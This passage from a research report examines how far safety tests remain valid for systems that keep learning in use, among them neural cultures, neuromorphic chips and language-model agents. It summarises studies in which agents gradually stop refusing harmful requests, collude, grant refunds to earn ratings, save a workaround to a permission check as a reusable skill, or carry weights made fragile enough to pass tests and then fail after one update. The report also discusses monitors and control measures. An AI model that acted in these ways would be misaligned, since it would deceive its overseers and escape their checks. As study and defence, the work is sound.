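6. Suspend learning during measurement wherever the hardware allows it. This is simple on Loihi 2, but nobody can do it cleanly with living cells. A drug that blocks plasticity, like the one in the Brainoware experiment, may alter behaviour in other ways. The practical alternative is to freeze the surrounding software and use a few short probes without feedback, in varied order, before and after the main session. A commenter on Cognitive Wonderland's article, who works in the field, praises a 2026 organoid experiment for separating training from performance in time, so that training pulses couldn't drive the behaviour under test.

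7. Keep some matching cultures that receive the probes but not the main session, and others that receive neither until the end. Differences between these groups give an estimate of how much the probes and the session each changed the cells.

8. Report performance as a curve over the session, with a separate line for each culture. An average can hide one culture that behaves dangerously, and a single figure can hide a system that is still changing when the test ends.

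9. Record every stimulus, with its time, electrode, voltage and duration, including calibration pulses and probes. Log rest periods, feeding, temperature and software versions as well. The log won't reveal the state of the synapses, but it lets another laboratory give a fresh culture the same history and see whether it ends up behaving the same way.

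## Deciding how long a test result stays valid

Even a careful test describes a system only as it was during the test, so someone has to decide how long to trust the result. For a system that learns in use, that depends on how fast it changes and whether the changes affect the behaviour the test measured.

### What a run without failures proves

If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the rule of thumb for failure-free tests puts its failure rate below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This works because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every trial, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%.

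This assumes that p stays constant. If the system changes measurably every 200 trials, the run covers 15 different states with 200 trials each, and the limit for any one state is 3/200, or 1.5%. The 0.1% figure still holds for the average of the 15 states, but one state could fail 1.5% of the time without pushing that average above 0.1% if the other 14 never failed.

Neither figure covers the state the system will be in when customers use it after the test. The evaluator also has to know how fast the failure rate can rise. Suppose the test puts the rate below 0.1%, the operator can tolerate 1%, and the rate can't rise by more than 0.05 percentage points a day. The result then stays valid for 18 days. The limit on the daily rise is very hard to establish, though the other two numbers are easy to get.

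A tester with a digital model can avoid part of this problem by switching off learning and running all 3,000 trials on copies of a single state. Nobody can do this with a neural culture, so the number of trials that fit in before the culture next changes limits what a test can show. Suppose a culture needs ten seconds between stimuli, as Ciampi and colleagues' did, and stays steady for two hours, about as long as a readout lasted in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Running 720 trials would take up the whole two hours, and even if the culture passed every one, the tester could only conclude that its failure rate during that time was below about 0.4%.

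### Why the evidence comes from language models

The best evidence on how behaviour changes after a test comes from language models and agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Researchers can ask these systems to do something harmful, let them learn for a while, and ask again. Records from living cells, such as Kim and colleagues' 12 hours of testing, track accuracy on a simple task. Cell cultures have no safety training, so these records can't show whether further learning weakens it.

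Both kinds of system pose the same basic problem, because the customer gets a later state of the system than the one the tester measured. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system by an internal state that changes with each input, output and piece of feedback, and that shapes the next output. Zhou and colleagues' equations for a neural culture have nearly the same form.

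Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning by where the change is stored. In-context learning depends on the text of the current session and disappears when the session ends. Stored learning uses notes, documents or tools that last from one session to the next. Weight-level learning changes the weights, which the other two leave fixed. A neural culture has rough counterparts to all three in activity that fades within seconds, files in the surrounding software, and synapses.

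The comparison is limited, partly because researchers can't copy a culture. With a digital agent, they can let one copy learn and keep another as it was, so any difference between the two must come from learning or chance. A digital model's weights also change only when something updates them, whereas about half of the change in a culture's synapses seems to be spontaneous. Studies of language models therefore probably understate how hard it would be to keep a test result current for living tissue.

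There is also little evidence from weight-level learning in real use, because no leading laboratory appears to ship it yet. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described the weights of deployed models as fixed between releases, and continual learning at scale as still some way off for frontier models. Pacchiardi and colleagues later listed weight changes after release as "under research". In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observed that the field still largely treats continual learning as managing context, the text a model takes as input.

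When laboratories retrain their models, they can test the new versions before releasing them. The CL1 is unusual because it is already on sale and its connections change during use, unlike those of far more capable AI systems.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, suggests that continual learners may soon be widely used and points out that many alignment techniques assume a single, static base model.

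### When only the text changes

A model's behaviour can change a good deal even when its weights don't. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained some models beforehand, then froze all the weights and let only the history in each model's prompt grow. In one experiment, an agent could solve a maths problem directly, losing 0.2 points, or run code, losing 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so running code was the better choice on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Over five rounds, the agent saw more and more easy problems before each test on hard ones.

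The largest fall was in a version of the small model Qwen3-4B trained with rewards for using code. It ran code on 57% of the hard problems at the start and on 17% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. The accuracy of the version without this training fell from 55% to 50%. The percentages fit a test of 157 problems, so the final gap in accuracy between the two versions is only about eight problems and could easily be chance, but the drop in code use is much too large to be chance.

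An agent that stops paying for code after a series of easy problems has drawn the wrong lesson from an unrepresentative sample, and it is a stretch to call that misalignment. But a few rounds of ordinary, harmless work were enough to make the first test result wrong.

In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, eight agents decided in each round whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. When four were enough, early successes led the rest to join. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero. In the version that needed four, the better of two methods of training against collusion lowered the starting rate from 77% to 36%, but the rate then rose again.

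Training held up better in a bargaining game, where agents had to keep pushing a number up or down, depending on their role. Models without special training broke their role more often as the rounds went on. A model that Han and colleagues had trained to stay in role rarely broke it in any of the six rounds. So a test result can stay valid in some settings, and the evaluator needs to know which settings those are.

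#### Agents that edit their own files

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants that can rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, again with fixed weights. Each of its 48 sequences has five everyday tasks from which an assistant may learn, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. A copy of the assistant that never learned takes the same safety tests for comparison. Typical failures are sharing private details with the wrong person and acting without permission. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive information only on request, when it should have done so by default.

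Across three recent models, the assistants that learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. The twins' zero is a result of the design, because Das and colleagues kept tests that the twin passed, then revised them in search of ones that the learner failed. Their count of every version they tried is more informative. The learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the twins failed 833 (24%).

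Even the smaller gap probably overstates what would happen in ordinary use, because the search targeted failures caused by learning. Many of the attempts are also revisions of the same task, so they provide less evidence than 3,435 independent tests would. Learning sometimes helped. In 242 cases only the twin failed, compared with 514 in which only the learner did. Learners also completed 47% of the tasks, compared with 36% for the twins. Learning probably does make these assistants less safe on average, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

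#### Sudden changes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows). In the main memory experiment, a coding agent summarised lessons from three rounds of programming work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these notes, but only 54.4% with the notes in its context. An instruction to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The weights never changed, so an operator could remove the cause by deleting the notes.

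Changes to the workflow had a similar effect. After a program spent 20 rounds improving another agent's coding workflow, that agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and selected one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request tends to do more harm.

The tool experiments are less useful for judging how long a result lasts. When Shao and colleagues offered agents software that contained hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.3% of it. That is a serious weakness, but the agents had it from the start, and a good test before release would have found it.

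Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 but had become much less safe by round 60. Between those tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each test used only ten questions, and this was a single simulation with one model, so the exact timing means little. But the experiment shows that five good results in a row don't guarantee a sixth, because a single event can matter more than the time since the last test.

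### When the weights change

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had changed their own weights through self-training. In one method, a model invents programming problems and then learns by solving them. Safety scores fell in every model that had learned from data it had generated, even where the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

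The researchers ran 200 steps of self-training on two models and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, without the sudden collapse seen in the customer-service agent. The decline was hard to reverse. For one model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. These experiments are the closest to weight-level learning in a deployed system, although the models learned from invented tasks in a laboratory rather than from customers.

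#### Telling drift from noise

Gradual decline is easier to manage with an expiry date, but only if a tester can measure the decline. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a small fall in a safety score may not reflect any change in the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts by measuring how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

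For this null test, each model answered every question twice. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would turn down resources or power its task didn't require. Across 40 versions and settings of the models, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

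Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a tester who used that set and reported "no change" might have missed a fall of more than ten points in refusals.

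More questions would make smaller changes detectable, but the number needed rises quickly. The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it from 3.2 points to 1 would take about 300 questions instead of 30.

To find out how the test responds to real changes, Kaplan trained copies of two models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The table gives the change in the percentage of acceptable answers to the questions about resources and power, relative to a copy of the same model trained only on correct medical advice.

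| Share of harmful advice in training | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen showed no detectable change in a test with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A few hundred words of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference. Kaplan found no sign that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then concealed it, because its reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers.

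Operators often shorten or switch off a model's reasoning to save money. Doing so after a safety test can invalidate the result, even if the weights stay the same. A test result should therefore state the settings it applies to, as well as the date.

Kaplan changed the weights deliberately, so the figures show what a test can detect, not how fast models drift in use. The null test is still worth adopting for other learning systems, but it needs an adjustment for living cells. A language model's weights are identical each time it answers, so any difference between two answers is noise, whereas two responses from a culture may also differ because the cells have changed. A tester could compare readings taken five minutes, an hour and a day apart, and extrapolate back to a gap of zero. The difference at zero is noise, and any increase over longer gaps is drift. However, the extra readings need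 extra stimulation, which may cause some of the drift.

### What input-output tests cannot certify

The studies so far measure changes after they happen. Ideally, a test before release would show that a model will stay safe when it learns. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based only on inputs and outputs can show this.

Here, a model counts as aligned if it never gives an output from a list of forbidden ones, and as robust if this remains true after one step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, on a given set of examples. Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still respond differently to the same update, so even an evaluator with unlimited questions can't tell which of the two will stay safe. This result holds for any list of forbidden outputs and any set of examples, including harmless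 examples.

The proof assumes that the network has more parameters than it needs for its task, as large language models generally do, and that it meets some mild technical conditions. Bakman and colleagues also show that the amount of bad behaviour a network can hide this way grows with the number of spare parameters. But they prove only that fragile networks exist, not how common they are.

To see whether this could happen in real language models, the researchers made fragile versions of two small models, then updated each version once using 32 harmless examples of people giving a chatbot instructions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

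| Model and update | Safe responses to harmful requests | Correct answers to trivia questions | Recovery of facts it was meant to forget (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary model, after one update | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0 |
| Fragile versions, before | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| Fragile versions, after one update | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Fragile versions, after one update on instructions from a different collection | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
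| Fragile versions, after one update on maths problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

Before the update, the fragile versions would have passed most safety tests. Afterwards, they answered nearly all the harmful requests in this set. But updating on maths problems did little damage, and the researchers couldn't produce the effect at all when they made the update a tenth as large.

Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and the ordinary models in their experiment stayed safe. But their result means that a model's answers to questions today are not enough on their own to certify that it will remain safe as it continues to learn. This matters most where somebody might have tampered with the model before the test.

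According to Bakman and colleagues, a certificate would have to rest on the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. An overseer can examine all three on a digital chip such as Loihi 2, and can try an update on a copy first. Nobody can read the weights of a neural culture, and its update rule is only partly known. A certificate for a culture would therefore have to rest on behaviour after the update, which an overseer can observe only by updating the culture that will go into use.

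The theorem doesn't directly cover cultures, because they don't learn by gradient descent, but the underlying difficulty still applies. Two cultures can respond alike today while their synapses differ, as Yaron and colleagues' "hidden memory" illustrates, so the same stimulation may change them differently.

### Testing whole histories

If a test of one state can't show how a system will behave later, evaluators can test how its behavior changes as it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluations should focus mainly on these changes. They think testing a system after every update would be even better, but impractical for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user.

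Under their proposal, evaluators would run a system through many long simulated histories before release. Some histories would follow a script, some would use simulated customers who react to the system, and some would let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and test the system's abilities and tendencies. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often it develops them. Evaluators could also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a particular copy in use will change.

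This proposal has not been tested in experiments, and realistic histories may be hard to produce. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series of posts on learning agents, points out that an agent may build up months of connected memories in use. A developer could invent a memory bank of the same size, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that connect real memories. The developer could instead test copies of the agent at intervals after release, but this would be expensive.

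#### Sensitivity to small differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that better simulations might not overcome. First, two copies of a system that start almost the same may develop very differently. If small differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather, forecasts fail after a certain time even when the rules governing the system are known.

Suppose an error in measuring a system's state grows 2.7-fold every day, and an evaluator knows the state to within a thousandth of the error that would matter. A forecast is then useful for about seven days. Measuring the state ten times more precisely would add only 2.3 days. This would be a serious problem for neural cultures, whose state nobody can measure nearly that precisely. With a digital model, the evaluator can record the state exactly but can't know what its users will type next week.

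#### More than one place to end up

The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends to keep. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. In a simple physical example, Baccetti and colleagues' simulated nanowire networks have two stable states at some voltages. Something similar may happen in agents. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, early success led towards universal collusion and early failure led away from it.

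If 300 simulated histories all end well, then by the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, fewer than 1% of similar histories end badly. For a product with a million users, that could still mean up to 10,000 bad endings. This estimate also applies only to histories like the simulated ones, and an attacker would look for a different kind.

Both obstacles are much easier to find than to rule out. Two similar histories that diverge rapidly show sensitivity. One history that ends badly shows that a bad attractor exists, but no number of good endings proves that there isn't one. Nobody yet knows how common either problem is in AI systems that learn, and Pacchiardi and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment.

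#### Update rules that bring copies together

Their most interesting suggestion is to design the learning so that these problems don't arise. An update rule F is contractive if it brings any two states closer together when both receive the same input x:

|F(z, x) − F(z′, x)| ≤ c · |z − z′|, with c below 1

Here z and z′ are the two states. The contraction works like the echo state property of a reservoir, but it applies to what the system has learned as well as to its passing activity. Small errors shrink, so forecasts stay accurate for longer, and two copies with the same inputs can't settle into different attractors.

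However, what the system learned early on is part of its state, so a contractive rule gradually erases it unless later inputs repeat it. That includes the safety training the system had on release. Contraction also doesn't make the final behaviour good, since a steady supply of bad inputs would bring every copy to the same bad result. A rule that pulls the weights back towards the released version would avoid most of this, but it would also limit how much the system could learn.

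A system's learning objective also affects how predictable it is. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect a system driven by curiosity to explore more widely, which would reveal more of its possible behaviours but make it harder to forecast. A system that tries to reduce surprise, as neurons do according to the theory behind DishBrain, should be steadier but may get stuck in a bad pattern. They also suggest limiting a system's experience to the amount over which evaluators can reliably forecast its behaviour, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts begin to fail.

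#### Objections to testing trajectories

One objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this may be true, but only experiments can settle it. This is a reasonable case for doing the research, but it gives a regulator no reason to approve a system before the results are in.

Filters on a system's outputs may not provide enough protection on their own. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that filters will keep catching clearly harmful outputs, but expect them to miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. Das and colleagues' assistants support this. A filter may not flag an email that gives a medical detail to an employer if it has no information about who should receive that detail.

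Critics could also argue that developers already explore possible behaviour through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, and by retraining models before release to see what they might become. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but say that current practice uses too little information about how each system will learn once deployed. A related objection is that thorough testing is already impossible because users can build their own agents around a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as another reason to study trajectories, since many of those agents learn.

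The last objection is that older research on online learning already offers suitable methods, such as running a full set of tests after each learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose assistant. They are right about assistants, but many devices that learn in hardware have only one task, and the older approach looks better for those. For example, an operator could pause Hajizada and colleagues' object recogniser on Loihi 2 after every batch of learning and test it on all 40 of its categories.

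### Setting an expiry date

When a system changes gradually, how long a test result stays valid depends on the test's sensitivity as well as the rate of change. Suppose a safety score falls by half a point a week and the test can reliably detect a fall of 3 points. The operator probably won't notice anything for six weeks. If a fall of 2 points would be dangerous, the operator needs a more sensitive test. Repeating the same test more often adds little unless the operator pools the results.

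Frequent tests are more useful against sudden changes. If a system is tested weekly and is equally likely to fail at any time between tests, a failure goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average and for up to seven. An expiry date should therefore come with a list of events that end the result's validity early, such as a new tool, a different reasoning setting or an unusually large batch of updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly recommends that evaluators report how long their results should last and define what would trigger a new test.

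If a system learns from repeated tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. Testers can easily avoid this with a digital system by testing a copy and then deleting it.

That isn't possible with a neural culture, so it makes more sense to test the procedure that produces the cultures. Evaluators could prepare many cultures in the same way, follow each one through its whole working life, and count each life as a single trial. If 300 independent cultures all finished without a failure, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cultures prepared and used that way would fail. If each culture needed an hour of training and two hours of use, a rack of 20 units could test all 300 in 45 hours, plus the time to grow the cells. The result would stay valid as long as the laboratory kept to the same procedure, although no individual culture would have been tested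 before use.

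## Monitoring and limiting change during use

An expiry date is based on an estimate of how fast a system will change, and the estimate can be wrong. An operator can check it by measuring change while the system is in use. The operator can also limit how much the system learns, or limit what it can do regardless of what it has learned.

### Counting the weights that change

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* proposes a simple measure for neuromorphic chips, the weight-change ratio:

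ratio = (weights modified in a time window) / (all weights)

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal write that many chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule updates a synapse. Counting flags would give the ratio without exporting the weights, which a company may treat as a trade secret. A low, steady ratio would suggest that the system is mostly frozen, while a sudden rise would suggest new learning, drift or tampering. If the ratio exceeded some threshold, the operator would have to slow the learning or isolate the system.

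The ratio ignores the size and effect of each change. If 50 of a chip's million synapses change enough to reverse an important decision, the ratio is 0.00005. If 50,000 change by amounts too small to affect any output, it is 0.05. A threshold of 0.01 would stop the harmless system and let the dangerous one keep running.

Hajizada and colleagues' object recogniser on Loihi 2 shows the same problem in a real design. Storing one new pattern writes 1,280 of up to 384,000 weights, or about 0.3%, whether the new object's label is right or wrong.

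The ratio also excludes changes that don't come from a learning rule. When drift ruined the accuracy of Joshi and colleagues' phase-change classifier, a count of learning updates would have stayed at zero. Nobody can measure the ratio in a neural culture, but it would be close to 1 even when nothing unusual was happening, because nearly every synapse changes all the time.

It isn't clear that the flags exist. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal name no chip that has them. None of the quantities that Intel's tutorial lets a learning rule change on Loihi 2 is an update flag, though a programmer could probably build a substitute from the tag, the spare variable at each synapse. The tutorial's example rule for weights has one negative term and one positive term. A second rule could change the tag by the same terms with both signs positive:

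ΔT = 2 · x₀ · y₁ + 2 · y₀ · x₁

The tag would then add up movement in both directions. If a weight rose by 19 and later fell by 19, comparing the weight before and after would show no change, but the tag would have risen by 38. This total would be better than a flag because it records how much the weight moved. But a tag holds only a limited range of values, so the operator would have to read and reset it before it filled up.

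A more useful measure would also take account of how much each weight matters:

D = Σᵢ Fᵢ (Δwᵢ)²

Here Δwᵢ is the change in weight i, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the system's outputs depend on that weight. Suppose the 50 decisive weights have F = 100 and move by 0.5, while the 50,000 trivial ones have F = 0.01 and move by 0.01. D is 1,250 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, so the dangerous change now scores far higher. However, using D requires estimating F from sample data, and the estimate goes out of date as the system learns.

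### Watching behaviour for change

Operators can monitor the system's behaviour instead of working out which weights matter. They choose a fixed set of probe inputs, record the system's answers during evaluation, and repeat the probes at intervals. This works on any substrate and detects drift as well as learning. However, it misses behaviour that the probes don't cover, and Bakman and colleagues proved that no test of inputs and outputs can show how a system will respond to its next update. In a neural culture, the probes also add stimulation.

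The simplest way to use the results is to raise an alarm when one reading is far from normal. This is slow to detect a small, lasting change, because each reading looks almost acceptable. Sequential change detection adds up the evidence instead. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is how far the latest error rate is above its normal level, in standard deviations. The allowance k, typically half the size of the change the operator wants to detect, stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit h.

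If the error rate rises by one standard deviation and stays there, an alarm that triggers on a single reading three standard deviations above normal takes about 44 readings, on average, to detect the change. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 10. With one set of probes a day, that is a week and a half instead of six weeks. The CUSUM also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one in 930 readings compared with one in 740. The single-reading alarm detects sudden, large jumps slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

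The operator has to keep the normal level fixed at its value on the day of the safety test. If software recalculates the level every week from recent readings, it will follow a slow decline downwards and never trigger an alarm. Because a system that learns is supposed to change in some ways, CUSUM is best suited to behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing to make a payment without authorisation.

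The monitor shouldn't learn from the system it monitors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that help to improve themselves, describes "evaluator drift", in which the criteria for judging updates change over time. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it has approved, its blind spots can get worse with each round. A fixed evaluator can also be wrong, but its errors don't change, so testers can find them.

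### Limiting what the system learns

#### Choosing when learning happens

Gating means allowing plasticity only at certain times or when a certain signal is present. A delivery robot could learn from the day's recordings overnight, and its operator could test it before it goes out in the morning. Hajizada and colleagues' novelty detector gates plasticity with a signal.

A gate is most useful if somebody can inspect a change before it takes effect. Gong and colleagues break self-improvement into three steps, in which the system generates candidate updates, selects one and commits it. They recommend including safety checks in the selection step. In their example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. An evaluator that tests only whether the code works will accept the skill, and later tasks will use it.

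Chips with local learning rules don't separate proposing a change from applying it. The learning engine writes each change as soon as the spikes trigger it, which leaves no chance to check it first. An operator could add a check by using two digital chips. One would learn from a copy of the inputs while the other served customers with its weights frozen, and the operator would transfer the new weights only after testing them. This doubles the hardware and delays the benefit of learning. The method is impossible with a neural culture, because nobody can copy or freeze one.

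#### Limiting how far the weights move

A limit on the size of each update is easy to set, but small updates can still add up to a large change. If each update can move a weight by at most 0.001, then 10,000 updates of that size in random directions will typically move it by about 0.1, but 10,000 in the same direction will move it by 10. An attacker who controls the inputs would try to push every update in the same direction. The operator should therefore also limit how far the weights can move from their values in the version that evaluators tested.

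In a linear readout, limiting the total distance each weight can move from its tested value guarantees a limit on how far the outputs can move. If a readout has 128 channels, each carrying a signal between 0 and 1, and no weight can move more than 0.01, then no output can move by more than 128 × 0.01, or 1.28, for a given set of signals. If the system's preferred answer leads the next one by more than twice that amount, or 2.56, learning in the readout can't change the decision. The guarantee is much weaker in a deep network, where changes in one layer can magnify changes in another. The limit also doesn't restrict drift in the reservoir that supplies the signals.

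#### Protecting the weights that matter most

A uniform limit holds back every weight equally, including those that the system could safely use to learn something new. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), protects weights in proportion to their importance. Catastrophic forgetting is what happens when training on a new task overwrites the weights that an old task relied on. Their method adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

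total = new-task error + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The old weights are wᵢ*, and λ sets how much the old task matters. F is the measure of importance from the monitoring formula above, estimated here from the old task's data. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5λ if F is 100, but only 0.00005λ if F is 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that matter least to the old task.

Elastic weight consolidation treats each weight's importance as independent of the others and assumes that it stays about the same as the weights change. Both assumptions become less accurate over a long series of tasks. The method also does badly when a system has to learn new categories and then tell them apart from old ones. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, used it to teach a network the ten handwritten digits two at a time. The network ended at about 20%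 accuracy, which is what it would score if it recognised only the last two digits.

Replay, which Hajizada and colleagues used for comparison, did far better in that test and is now standard. With large pretrained models, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. This reduces forgetting, but the model usually learns less too (Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024). Adapters also make oversight easier because everything new is in one small file, but they don't guarantee safety, since an adapter can change the behaviour of the whole model.

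Some versions of these methods aim specifically to preserve safety training. Gong and colleagues list several, including Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, but regard it as an open question whether protections that hold after one update will still hold after a long series of different ones.

#### The cost of holding a system still

All of these limits reduce a system's ability to adapt, which is usually the reason for using hardware that learns. Once all the prototype neurons in Hajizada and colleagues' recogniser are in use and protected, it can't learn another object. A fraud detector that must stay close to its tested version will gradually get worse as criminals change their methods. Its operator may then see more errors from too little learning than from too much.

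Learning for a long time can cause the same problem even when change is not limited. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) describes a network trained to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from close to 90% early on to below 80% by the 2,000th, about as bad as a linear classifier. The network was getting worse at learning new things, which is different from forgetting old ones. Many of its units had stopped responding to any input, and its weights had grown large.

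Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the least useful units to random values. With it, the network stayed able to learn. Lyle and colleagues later argued, in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), that several independent mechanisms cause the decline in learning ability. They got good results by combining two standard techniques, one that keeps signals in range and one that shrinks the weights.

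These remedies complicate monitoring. When continual backpropagation resets a unit, it sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the output changes little at first, but the weight-change ratio still rises. Shrinking the weights changes nearly all of them at every step. Operators who use either method need to record these maintenance changes separately from those caused by learning, or a real problem could go unnoticed among the routine changes.

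### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can limit the harm a system does even when nobody can be sure what it will learn. A common design has a learning controller, a simple backup that never learns, and a monitor that switches between them. Lui Sha described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The learning controller can be too complicated to verify, as long as engineers verify the monitor and the backup.

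The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose a robot has to stay out of an area and needs three metres to brake. The monitor has to switch at least three metres before the edge, and earlier still if its sensors are slow. Much of the engineering effort goes into finding the last safe switching point for every speed, load and direction.

Aviation has the longest experience with this approach. Its record includes one fatal accident.

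#### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but became powerful as it came down, so the control system had to vary its gain, which is how strongly it moves the surfaces to correct an error. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the surfaces just began to oscillate, then kept that oscillation below a set size, in effect searching for the highest stable gain.

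The system's adaptation was very limited. It adjusted one gain for each of the aircraft's three axes and kept no lasting record of its past operation. The engineers also set maximum and minimum gains, duplicated most of the electronics, and ran fixed-gain channels alongside the adaptive ones. The fixed channels were enough to fly the aircraft if the adaptive part failed.

The adaptive control system in the third X-15 flew 65 times and did well on most flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped the aircraft's motion earlier during re-entry.

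It also hid faults. When one channel failed, the remaining one raised its gain to compensate. Two lasting failures affected performance in flight, and the pilot noticed only one. Technicians found eight other failed components on the ground. Pilots also missed some familiar warnings, such as the nose dropping as the aircraft slowed down, because the system corrected for them. The same could happen with any adaptive system that makes up for damage, so an operator should monitor how much it is compensating as well as how well it performs.

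The adaptation depended on a signal that could be wrong. Electrical noise could look like oscillation and reduce the gain when the pilot needed it. A large command from the pilot could overload the electronics and mask real oscillation, so the gain rose past the stable limit. NASA reports two flights in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces and pitch control was using all of their available movement.

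On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment affected the X-15's control and guidance systems, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet, at nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of a spin, but the adaptive system was then overloaded in the way engineers had seen before, and the aircraft kept swinging about all three axes until the forces broke it up. The pilot, Michael Adams, died.

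*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The adaptive system wasn't the only cause. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also points to failures in the electrical power and instruments, and to flaws in how the cockpit presented information to the pilot. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reproduces the system's behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposes a provably stable replacement.

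Many of the X-15's protections were designed to handle broken components, but in the overloads the gain changer worked as designed and responded to a misleading signal. The fixed-gain channels were also a poor fallback, because they shared tail surfaces and actuators with the system they replaced, and those actuators were already at their limits.

#### The F-15

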